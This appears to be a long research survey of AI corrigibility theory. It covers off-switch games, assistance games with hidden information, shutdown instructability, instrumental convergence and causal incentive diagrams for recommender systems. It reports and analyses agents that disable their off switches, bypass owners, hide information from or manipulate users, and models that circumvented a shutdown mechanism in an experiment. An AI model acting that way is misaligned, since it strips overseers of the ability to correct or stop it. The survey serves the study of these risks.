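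Waiting helps the robot only if the human's decision depends on $U_a$. If the switch were triggered at random, waiting would yield a fixed fraction of $\mathbb{E}[U_a]$, which is never more than the robot could expect from the better of acting and switching itself off. A robot that is certain of $U_a$ also gains nothing by waiting, because it has nothing to learn from the human's decision, and it is willing to wait only if the human is rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think such a robot is sometimes right not to wait, and give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

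They then consider a human who makes more mistakes when less is at stake:

$$\pi(U_a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U_a/\beta}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means more mistakes. An owner who misjudges tasks worth 10 or −10 one time in ten has a $\beta$ of about 4.55. The same owner would misjudge tasks worth 1 or −1 about 45% of the time. If such a task had a 0.6 chance of being good, waiting would yield about 0.15 and acting at once would yield 0.2. So a robot that leaves its switch alone for important tasks may bypass its owner on trivial ones.

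If the robot's belief about $U_a$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U_a)] - |\mu| \Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi'$ is the rate at which the human's probability of allowing the action increases with the action's value, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules what the robot would have done alone. The second term is the expected loss if the human overruled at random. Waiting is therefore best when the robot is unsure and the human's choices closely track the action's value.

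In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait, which might tempt designers to make it as unsure as possible, but it also lowered the value the robot produced. The loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from.

The model has only one round, and the robot learns only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what the human wants, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* concludes that deference depends on both how information reaches the agent and how well calibrated the agent is. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises the more basic objection that the robot in this game is already trying to maximize the human's utility, which nobody knows how to ensure.

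In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) rebuild the game so that the robot learns the human's utility function from stated preferences. They prove that if the human is boundedly rational, the robot stays under supervision only if it models its own uncertainty about that function instead of working from a single best prediction.

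A common kind of training data could weaken a robot's deference to people. People who compare two answers from a language model usually have to pick one, even if they find them incomparable. They may then choose differently on different days, which makes them look irrational, and a robot has less reason to defer to someone who looks irrational.

### When the robot knows something the human does not

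*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows. In its example, an AI assistant obtains code to help someone delete files. Only the human knows whether the computer's operating system is old or new, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

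| Operating system | Running legacy code | Running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the human should refuse on the old system, where running the code averages −1, and agree on the new one, where it averages 2, for an expected payoff of 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The human can then infer from a request that the code is modern, and should still refuse on the old system and agree on the new one. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. No other pair of policies does as well, so an assistant with the same payoff function as the human sometimes bypasses the human, even one who is perfectly rational.

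Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always wait without loss if it knows nothing the human doesn't, and that it never needs to wait if the human knows nothing the assistant doesn't. Telling the human more can nevertheless make the assistant wait less often.

In a variant, the operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is type A or B. Type A is worth 1, −2 and 3 on the three versions, and type B is worth −5, 3 and 3. If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the best assistant always waits, and the human agrees only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (3 + 3)/6 = 1. If the human sees the whole number, the best assistant runs type A without asking and waits only with type B, which the human refuses only on version 1.0. The average payoff rises to (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 ≈ 1.33, even though the human now decides only whether to run type B.

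An assistant may also wait less often when it knows less, when it can send the human more messages, or when the human can send it fewer. In one construction, one additional message changes the assistant from always waiting to almost never waiting. Waiting is always safe again only if the assistant can communicate everything it observes.

More information or communication never lowers the payoff of the best pair of policies, but a human who ignores what the assistant's request implies can get a lower payoff with more information. Garber and colleagues assume throughout that there is a single round, that the human and the assistant share a payoff, and that human feedback doesn't reduce that payoff.

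### Hiding information for the human's benefit

An assistant that shares the human's goals may also have reason to control what the human sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld et al., 2025) defines an action as *interfering* with the human's observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same reward but given the human more information.

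In an example from Emmons and colleagues, a user asks an assistant which versions of a software package are available. Some versions don't work with the user's other software, and only the assistant knows which. Suppose four are available and one works. A user who picks from the full list has a one in four chance of success, but if the assistant hides the other three, the user will pick the right one. Emmons and colleagues prove that in some games like this, every optimal pair of policies includes such interference.

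The assistant hides versions because it has private information and no other way to share it. If it has no private information, or can send the human unlimited messages, some optimal pair avoids interference. The proof for the case without private information starts from an optimal pair in which the assistant interferes. If the assistant instead gives the human the full observation, the human can add the missing noise privately and choose as before, so the new pair is also optimal.

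A user who knows that the assistant hides incompatible versions can tell from the filtered list which versions work, so they are not really worse informed. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, and prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids it in this sense. They call it interference rather than deception because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs, though less certain ones.

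An assistant may also interfere to find out what the human wants. Suppose a user cares a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics processors and a little about its brand. Two machines are available, and neither is built for graphics. The assistant will later have to book machines for the user. If it misdescribes one as a graphics machine, the user's choice will reveal the stronger preference. The user could reveal it without being misled, but only by sometimes choosing the less preferred brand as a code. If the user and assistant could communicate freely with each other, the assistant would not need to mislead the user.

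A third reason is that the human makes mistakes. Suppose a user must choose between two settings for a command, one worth 0 and the other worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The user can learn which setting is better from a short summary, or both which is better and by how much from the full manual. The user follows the same error model as in the off-switch game, with $\beta = 1$. After reading the summary, the user expects a difference of 4 and chooses correctly 98% of the time, for an average value of 3.93. After reading the manual, the user chooses correctly 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is 7, for an average value of 3.86. The assistant should therefore withhold the manual, even though the user could know everything the assistant knows.

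Emmons and colleagues prove that such a game exists for every level of human rationality short of perfect. But the example depends on this particular error model and doesn't include the effort of reading a long document, which is the more familiar reason to prefer a summary.

They also ran an experiment to see how much an assistant should hide. In each simulated game, the human chose one of five products, each worth the sum of two qualities drawn at random between 0 and 1. The human saw one quality of each product. The assistant saw the other quality of some products and could remove products from the human's view. They simulated 30,000 games for each setting.

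When the assistant saw the second quality of two products and the human chose almost at random, it was best to hide four of the five products, leaving the human no choice. This is because a random choice is worth 1 on average, while the assistant's own pick is worth about 1.21. But a human who reliably picks the best visible quality gets about 1.33 with nothing hidden, so taking the decision away would lower the payoff. For more rational humans, the assistant had to weigh what the human could infer from a product being hidden against what the human lost by not seeing it. When the assistant had no private information, each additional hidden product lowered the payoff, and hiding became more worthwhile the more the assistant knew.

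These games are small. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero as the first scalable way to solve games of this kind. The system was effective in a version of Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

If a shared utility function does not guarantee deference, one can instead ask directly what would keep the human in control. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, do this for a chatbot that can manipulate its user and may or may not shut down when asked. Let $H = 0$ be a request to shut down, $S = 0$ the shutdown itself, and $U$ the user's utility. They propose three conditions:

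- *Obedience*: the agent is certain to shut down if the user asks, so $P(S = 0 \mid do(H = 0)) = 1$.
- *Vigilance*: the user asks for shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, continuing has a lower expected utility than shutting down. The agent has to behave in a way that makes this certain.
- *Caution*: shutting down would not leave the user worse off than a neutral level of utility, so $\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \ge 0$.

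An agent that is only obedient could deceive or threaten the user into not asking it to shut down. Even with vigilance, the agent could make itself so indispensable that the user would have no reason to ask. Caution prevents this by requiring that the user's expected utility be at least 0 if the agent always shut down. Carey and Everitt call an agent that meets all three conditions *shutdown instructable*, and prove that its expected utility for the user is at least 0. Whenever continuing would be worse than shutting down, a vigilant user asks and an obedient agent stops, so the user does at least as well as if the agent always shut down.

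A chatbot can serve its user's interests without meeting these conditions. Suppose it manipulates the user, works out what the user really wants, and then does the opposite of what the user asks. It still shuts down whenever it should, so it is shutdown aligned in the sense defined earlier. But if the user simply wanted to be obeyed, this chatbot would give them a utility of −1, compared with 0 for shutting down.

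Carey and Everitt call an agent *non-obstructive* if it would still be at least as good as shutdown after a change in the user's values and behaviour. They prove that an agent is non-obstructive under every change that leaves a vigilant user vigilant if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. Shutdown alignment does not guarantee non-obstruction under these changes.

The off-switch game is an instance of *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), in which an agent maximizes a human user's utility function while learning it from the user's behaviour. A CIRL agent is shutdown aligned if it can work out the user's values with certainty, controls whether it shuts down, and knows everything the user has observed, and if the user never asks for an unnecessary shutdown. These are strong assumptions, and Carey and Everitt give a counterexample showing that shutdown alignment can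 fail without them.

In the counterexample, a user has one of three equally likely preferences, and the CIRL agent has three matching actions. A user who is not manipulated reports the preference accurately. The agent considers two models of how manipulation changes the report. If it is confident enough in one of them, its best policy is to manipulate the user and correct for the distortion it expects. This yields a utility of more than 2/3 if the agent has the right model and −2/3 if it has the wrong one. An agent that left the user alone and acted on the report would get 2/3 in either case. The CIRL agent has the right utility function but does harm when it is wrong about how the user will respond.

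Carey and Everitt's algorithm maximizes any objective subject to the three conditions. They concede that directly checking vigilance and caution requires the user's utility function, and that a designer who had that function could simply maximize it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead gives the agent a small set of separate utilities, including one for keeping the off switch working. It proves that these ensure *corrigibility*, the willingness to accept correction and shutdown, in an adapted one-round version of Garber and colleagues' game.

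Researchers also disagree about whether an agent may influence the request to shut down. The philosopher Elliott Thornley requires that the agent not try to prevent or cause the pressing of its shutdown button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing requests, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. Such an agent could have an ICI on the request, so it would be wrong to require that agents have none.

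### Convergent instrumental goals

The off switch is one example of *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will want some of the same means, such as resources, power and their own survival. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, these means are useful for many goals, so many agents will probably pursue them.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this inference conflates separate claims. *Goal realization* is the claim that some means would help achieve a wide range of goals. *Goal pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those means. *Catastrophic goal pursuit* is the claim that they would do so to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad would find money useful but would not rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught, because Thorstad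 also cares about other things. The argument that AI systems will seek power over humanity requires the catastrophic claim, and Thorstad argues that neither the leading informal arguments nor the leading theorems establish it.

The two robots support part of this argument. Neither can do any good once it is off, but only one disables its off switch. An instrumental control incentive (ICI) is closer to goal realization than to goal pursuit, because it means that a variable matters to the agent's success but doesn't determine what the agent will do about it.

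Some of Thorstad's evidence is weaker. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused with sensible moral reasons. But a model's answers may differ from its actions. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and others in which several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes circumvented a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take priority over other instructions. This is far from catastrophic power-seeking, but it shows that some models pursue continued operation as well as benefit from it.

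Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but doubts that it predicts much, because one often can't say which of an agent's options would give it more power without knowing its final goals. The claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

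### Whether the incentives are harmless

When the agent and principal share a utility function, these incentives can benefit the principal. The robot that is certain disables its switch because this gives its owner a utility of 10 instead of 7, and the assistant hides software versions so that the user picks one that works. Emmons and colleagues note that all the interference they study is for the human's benefit, and conclude that interference is not always bad.

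The reply is correct if the utility function includes everything the principal cares about and the agent's beliefs are accurate. But the robot that is certain may be mistaken. If the task really has a 0.6 chance of being good and the owner errs only 10% of the time, disabling the switch yields an expected utility of 2 instead of 5, even though robot and owner have the same utility function. An owner who finds the switch disabled cannot tell whether the robot knew better, was mistaken or wanted something else.

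The utility function may also leave something out. Garber and colleagues point out that the payoff function that best describes what a human acts to maximize may not capture all of that human's preferences. Suppose the owner of the robot that is certain values having the final say at 4. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 7 + 4 = 11 to the owner, and disabling it is worth 10. A robot whose payoff covers only the task will still disable it, because 10 is more than 7. The robot and its owner never fully shared a utility function, but nobody would notice this from tasks where the robot had no reason to bypass its owner.

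Adding the missing 4 to the robot's utility function would solve this problem. The switch would then be something the owner values for its own sake, so the robot's ICI on it would pass even the strict reading. But if the task were worth 100, the owner's mistaken presses would reduce utility by 30 on average, and the robot would disable the switch again. That is the right decision if having the final say is worth only 4. As a partial safeguard for assistants that hide information, Emmons and colleagues suggest telling users when this happens and letting them override it.

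Some principals may want a robot never to evade a shutdown instruction, however much it could gain. No finite bonus for obeying guarantees this, because a valuable enough task can outweigh it. Benavoli and colleagues therefore give the shutdown instruction *lexical priority*, so the robot compares its options by how well they follow the instruction and considers the task only to break ties.

But the robot would also obey a disastrous instruction. Carey and Everitt give the example of a system that runs an electricity network, where switching the system off directly could be dangerous. They suggest that shutting down should ideally mean handing control back to the user responsibly. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* makes its requirements depend on the circumstances, since the desirable shutdown behaviour may vary. Someone then has to specify in advance when the robot must obey.

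## How the choice of model changes the verdict

The original recommender fails the containment condition because it has an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on agitation, which its designers don't value. But the same recommender, with the same code and users, could pass if someone drew its causal diagram differently.

### Two drawings of one learner

Carey credits the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with an example about *Q-learning*, in which a system estimates from experience how much reward each action leads to and picks the action with the highest estimate. If we model the system as maximizing reward, its action affects the next state, which affects the reward, so the graph admits an ICI on the next state. If we model it as maximizing its estimate, its utility is $q(s, d) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s, d]$, which depends only on the current state $s$ and the action $d$. No path leads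 from the action through the next state to utility, so an ICI on the next state is impossible.

Suppose the recommender learns this way and now estimates 3 clicks for plain posts and 6 for provoking ones. If we model it as maximizing clicks, it has the usual ICI on agitation. If we model it as maximizing its estimate, it scores 6 for provoking posts whether or not anyone becomes agitated, so it has no ICI on agitation and meets the containment condition. The second model still admits an impact incentive on agitation, but the agitation counts only as a side effect, even though the estimate is 6 only because agitated users click more.

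Both models are accurate, but the estimate model describes the recommender with its learning frozen, while the click model describes the recommender together with the training that shapes it. If agitation stopped adding clicks tonight, the recommender would still show provoking posts tomorrow, because its estimate would still be 6 for provoking posts and 3 for plain ones. With more training, the 6 would fall to 2 and the recommender would switch to plain posts. Designers worried about manipulation need the click model, because it explains why the recommender came to favor provoking posts.

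### Actor and critic

An *actor-critic* system divides this work between two components. The critic predicts the reward for each action and is scored on its accuracy. The actor picks an action, and its utility is the critic's prediction for that action. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) reports that Christiano used such a system to question incentive analysis. If we model only the critic as an agent, no path from its prediction to its accuracy runs through the state or the reward, so we would conclude that the system isn't trying to influence either.

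Modelling the actor as a second agent doesn't help if we apply the single-agent criterion to each component separately. In the recommender, the actor gets 6 for choosing provoking posts because the critic predicts 6, whatever happens to the users. The critic is rewarded only for correct predictions. But if agitation stopped adding clicks, the critic would lower its prediction from 6 to 2, and the actor would switch to plain posts. Together they adapt to the effect of agitation, and we miss this adaptation if we hold one fixed while examining the other.

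A coarser diagram has a single agent that chooses posts to maximize clicks, and this diagram admits the expected ICI on agitation. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, prove that this kind of simplification is legitimate for the actor-critic system. They require the simple model to predict the same behaviour as the detailed one under every intervention that has a counterpart in both. Suppose there are two actions and two states. Let $s_a$ be the probability that action $a$ leads to state 1, and let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be the probabilities of a reward in the two states. The critic's best prediction for action $a$ is

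$$s_a r_1 + (1 - s_a) r_0,$$

and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. This quantity is also the expected reward from action $a$, so a single agent that maximized reward would make the same choice for any values of these probabilities.

### Why every arrow must be causal

Both drawings of the Q-learner can be right, but sometimes only one drawing of a system is. Carey gives an example in which a decision $D$ is 0 or 1 and a variable $W$ copies it. Utility is $U = W + D$ in one model and $U = 2D$ in the other. In both, the agent chooses 1 and gets a utility of 2. In the first model, utility would fall to 1 if $D$ stayed at 1 but $W$ took the value it has when $D = 0$, so there is an ICI on $W$. In the second, no arrow leads from $W$ to utility, so there is no ICI on $W$.

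We can think of $D$ as a switch and $W$ as a lamp. The lamp supplies half the utility in one model and only indicates that the switch is on in the other. We cannot tell which model is right by watching the agent, because every policy gives the same probabilities for $D$, $W$ and $U$ in both. We could find out by unscrewing the bulb while the switch is on, which would lower the agent's utility by 1 in the first model and leave it unchanged in the second.

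Heckerman and Shachter's weaker definition of a causal influence diagram allows both drawings, because it requires only that every variable that responds to the decision be downstream of it. If the principal doesn't care about the lamp, the agent would fail the containment condition in one drawing and pass in the other. Incentive analysis therefore needs a diagram in which every arrow is causal and every drawn variable that directly causes utility has an arrow to it.

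### Finding agents by experiment

Kenton and colleagues propose an experimental way to identify decision and utility nodes. They give each variable a *mechanism*, which describes how the variable depends on its parents. Changing a variable affects a single episode, while changing its mechanism affects every episode, so an agent can learn about the change and adapt.

In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 for choosing left. The mouse would learn to choose left if the cheese were usually on the left, or if the ice usually sent it the wrong way.

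Two further experiments sort the nodes:

- To check that the mouse's choice is a decision, the experimenters stop it from affecting where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then ignores changes to the location of the cheese, it had been responding to them because of what its choice could achieve.
- To find out what the mouse values, they stop its position from affecting whether it gets the cheese. The mouse then ignores changes to the ice, so its position was only a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model, and the mouse still responds to changes in how it can get it, so this is its utility.

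Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct diagram, assuming that agents respond optimally to every change and break ties consistently, and that the experimenters can alter every mechanism in a way the agents can learn about.

The experimenters also have to decide what belongs to the system. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat on the wall would behave as before, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. Likewise, if the experiment includes retraining the recommender, the procedure identifies the posts as a decision made for the sake of clicks. Otherwise nothing adapts, and the procedure finds no agent. Carey also notes that such methods still depend on which variables we regard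 as mechanisms.

### Dependencies that the diagram leaves out

*Agent Incentives* proposes scoring a recommender by the number of clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinions. No path in its diagram leads from the posts through the user's changed opinions to the score, so the diagram rules out an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on those opinions. Kenton and colleagues object that this conclusion depends on how the designers obtained the predictions.

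Suppose the designers fitted the predictions to past clicks. Provoking posts agitated the users in that data, and agitation added 4 clicks, so the model predicts 6 clicks for provoking posts and 3 for plain ones. The recommender shows provoking posts because agitation adds clicks, even though no arrow in the causal diagram leads from agitation to the recommender's score. If agitation added only 0.5 clicks, the refitted predictions would be 2.5 and 3, and the recommender would switch to plain posts. If the designers had instead estimated how often calm users click, the predictions would be 2 and 3 however strongly agitation affected real users.

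The two designs can share a diagram, but only the one based on calm users removes the incentive. Kenton and colleagues think the earlier paper probably meant that design. They conclude that the graphical criteria can be trusted only when agents' decision rules are the only mechanisms that adapt to other mechanisms. The containment condition's guarantee that an agent passes regardless of the model's numbers therefore also depends on how the designers built the score.

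### Several decisions

As the combination lock showed, an incentive at one decision can depend on what the agent does at its others. Carey distinguishes four claims about such an incentive, each of which implies the next:

1. The incentive exists whatever policy the agent follows at its other decisions.
2. It exists under every optimal policy.
3. It exists under at least one optimal policy.
4. It exists under at least one policy, optimal or not.

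In the lock example, where the combination is 9-9, every claim except the first is true of the ICI on the second digit. If the lock also opens whenever the first digit is 0, starting with 9 and starting with 0 are both optimal, but the second digit matters only after a 9. The ICI then exists under some optimal policies but not all.

Designers who want to rule out an incentive should therefore show that even the fourth claim is false. The second claim is more suitable for the coverage condition, which requires the agent to have certain incentives, because the agent might follow any of its optimal policies.

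We could instead treat the whole policy as one decision, so that the agent chooses both digits at once. There is then no ICI on the second digit of the modified lock, because an agent that starts with 0 does just as well without it. Everitt and colleagues note that this approach also no longer shows which decision an incentive belongs to.

Sometimes we can analyse a later decision without knowing how the agent makes the earlier ones. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* gives a sufficient condition for splitting a model into two stages: the variables that link the stages are d-separated from the later utilities, given the later decisions and what the agent observes when making them. Suppose a lock opens on 1-1 and on 9-9. If the agent sees the first digit before choosing the second, copying it is best, however the agent chose the first. If the agent has forgotten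 the first digit, the best second digit depends on its rule for choosing the first, so we have to analyse both together.

### When other agents adapt

We can study one agent among several by holding the others' policies fixed and treating their decisions as chance nodes, but this can miss the agent's main reason for acting. Suppose a manager decides whether good work earns a bonus, which head office pays. The manager values only the work, at 5. The worker loses 1 by working and gains 3 from the bonus. The worker finds out about this month's bonus only after deciding whether to work, but knows the manager's usual practice.

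In the diagram, the bonus affects only the worker's utility, so no path leads from the manager's decision to the manager's utility. If the worker's policy is fixed, the manager gets the same utility with or without the bonus and has no ICI on anything. But a worker who knows the manager's policy will work if the manager offers bonuses, for a gain of 3 − 1 = 2, and not otherwise. A policy of offering bonuses is therefore worth 5 to the manager.

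Kenton and colleagues discuss a case with this structure. Their procedure wrongly classifies the equivalents of the manager's decision and utility as chance nodes, because its assumptions exclude agents that choose a policy for its effect on other agents' policies.

Everitt and colleagues explain that most incentive concepts involve hypothetical changes, such as giving an agent more information or control, and that other agents may adapt to those changes. The single-agent criteria are safe to use only if no other mechanism adapts. Carey adds that modelling the others as agents could rule out some incentives. A chance node can behave in any way, but a rival that plays its best response may never behave in the way that would create the incentive.

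### When a group counts as one agent

It may also be unclear how many agents a diagram should contain. When a human and a robot share a utility function, Kenton and colleagues' procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent, which Kenton and colleagues regard as a mistake. Jørgensen and colleagues show why sharing a utility function isn't enough to make two agents one. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and 0 if their choices differ. A single agent making both choices would choose 1 each time. Two separate agents can both keep choosing 0, because neither gains by switching alone. They would act as one if each expected the other to respond to its choice.

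In a simulation, Jørgensen and colleagues tested how well a single agent can stand in for a group. A thousand citizens in five countries voted on how much their countries should pollute. The researchers modelled each country as one agent and predicted how pollution would change when the citizens' preferences did. They compared these predictions with a baseline that assumed no change.

| How each country decides | Change in prediction error compared with the baseline |
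|---|---|
| Citizens report their preferences, with payments that make honesty worthwhile | −95.0% |
| The median vote wins | −88.6% |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | +9.3% |

So whether it is useful to treat a country as an agent with incentives of its own depends on how its citizens vote.

### Variables left out of the diagram

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure takes the list of variables as given, and that the list affects the result. In their example, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, someone builds the thermometer, and its readings are either correct or not. With all three variables included, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while leaving out correctness makes it the utility.

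Similar omissions change the verdict on the original recommender. Suppose again that its designers care only about fit, and that clicks equal fit plus whatever agitation adds.

| Variables besides the posts | Agent's utility nodes | Chance variables with an ICI | Containment condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit, agitation, clicks | Clicks | Fit, agitation | Fails |
| Fit, clicks | Clicks | Fit | Passes |
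| Fit, agitation | Fit, agitation | None | Passes |

If the diagram omits agitation, a direct arrow from posts to clicks represents agitation's effect. If it omits clicks, the procedure labels both causes of clicks as utilities, which the containment condition exempts. None of these diagrams is false, but the recommender fails the condition only if someone thought to include agitation as a variable. This weakens one of the condition's attractions, which was that the recommender would fail even if nobody had thought of agitation as a danger.

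The exemption for utility nodes is a modelling choice. Jørgensen and colleagues prefer to treat utilities as functions of other variables. They give the example of one agent that wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another that wants as few as possible. The two utilities are logically connected, so no experiment could change one without changing the other. If we followed this approach, clicks would be an ordinary variable, and even a recommender whose posts agitated nobody would fail the containment condition, because its designers value fit, not clicks.

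Vassend offers a rule for drawing the arrows into utility nodes. A variable gets its own utility node only if it adds value once its direct effects are in place, so the coffee robot's beans would not get one. This rule would make the strict reading of "valued" less arbitrary, but the modeler still has to choose the variables first.

An omission can also hide a link between two parts of a model. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* describes a consumer who divides spending between two periods. In the simplest version, only savings connect the periods. In another, spending more now creates a habit that makes the same spending less satisfying later. A modeller who connected the periods only through savings would conclude that the consumer has no ICI on the habit, but the graph admits one once the model includes the habit's effect on later utility.

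### The agent's model and the true one

Even a complete and accurate diagram may differ from the agent's own model of the situation. Carey evaluates ICIs in a model of the real situation and intention in a model of the agent's beliefs. Suppose the recommender believes that agitation adds 4 clicks, when it adds none. It expects 6 clicks from provoking posts and 3 from plain ones, so it shows provoking posts and gets only 2. It intends to agitate users, but there is no ICI on agitation, because an optimal agent would show plain posts and get 3 clicks whatever the users' mood. A containment check based on ICIs in the true model would pass a recommender that is trying to agitate people.

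If the recommender makes the opposite error, believing that agitation adds no clicks when it adds 4, it shows plain posts and does not intend to agitate anyone. The ICI in the true model then indicates what the recommender might do if it learned that agitation adds clicks.

The agent may also divide events more or less finely than the modeller does, as in the problem of closeness. Richens and Everitt's theorem suggests that the gap between the two diagrams should narrow as agents become more capable. But Carey points out that present systems don't adapt well to every change, and that an agent may store its knowledge in millions of numerical weights that its designers can't easily read.
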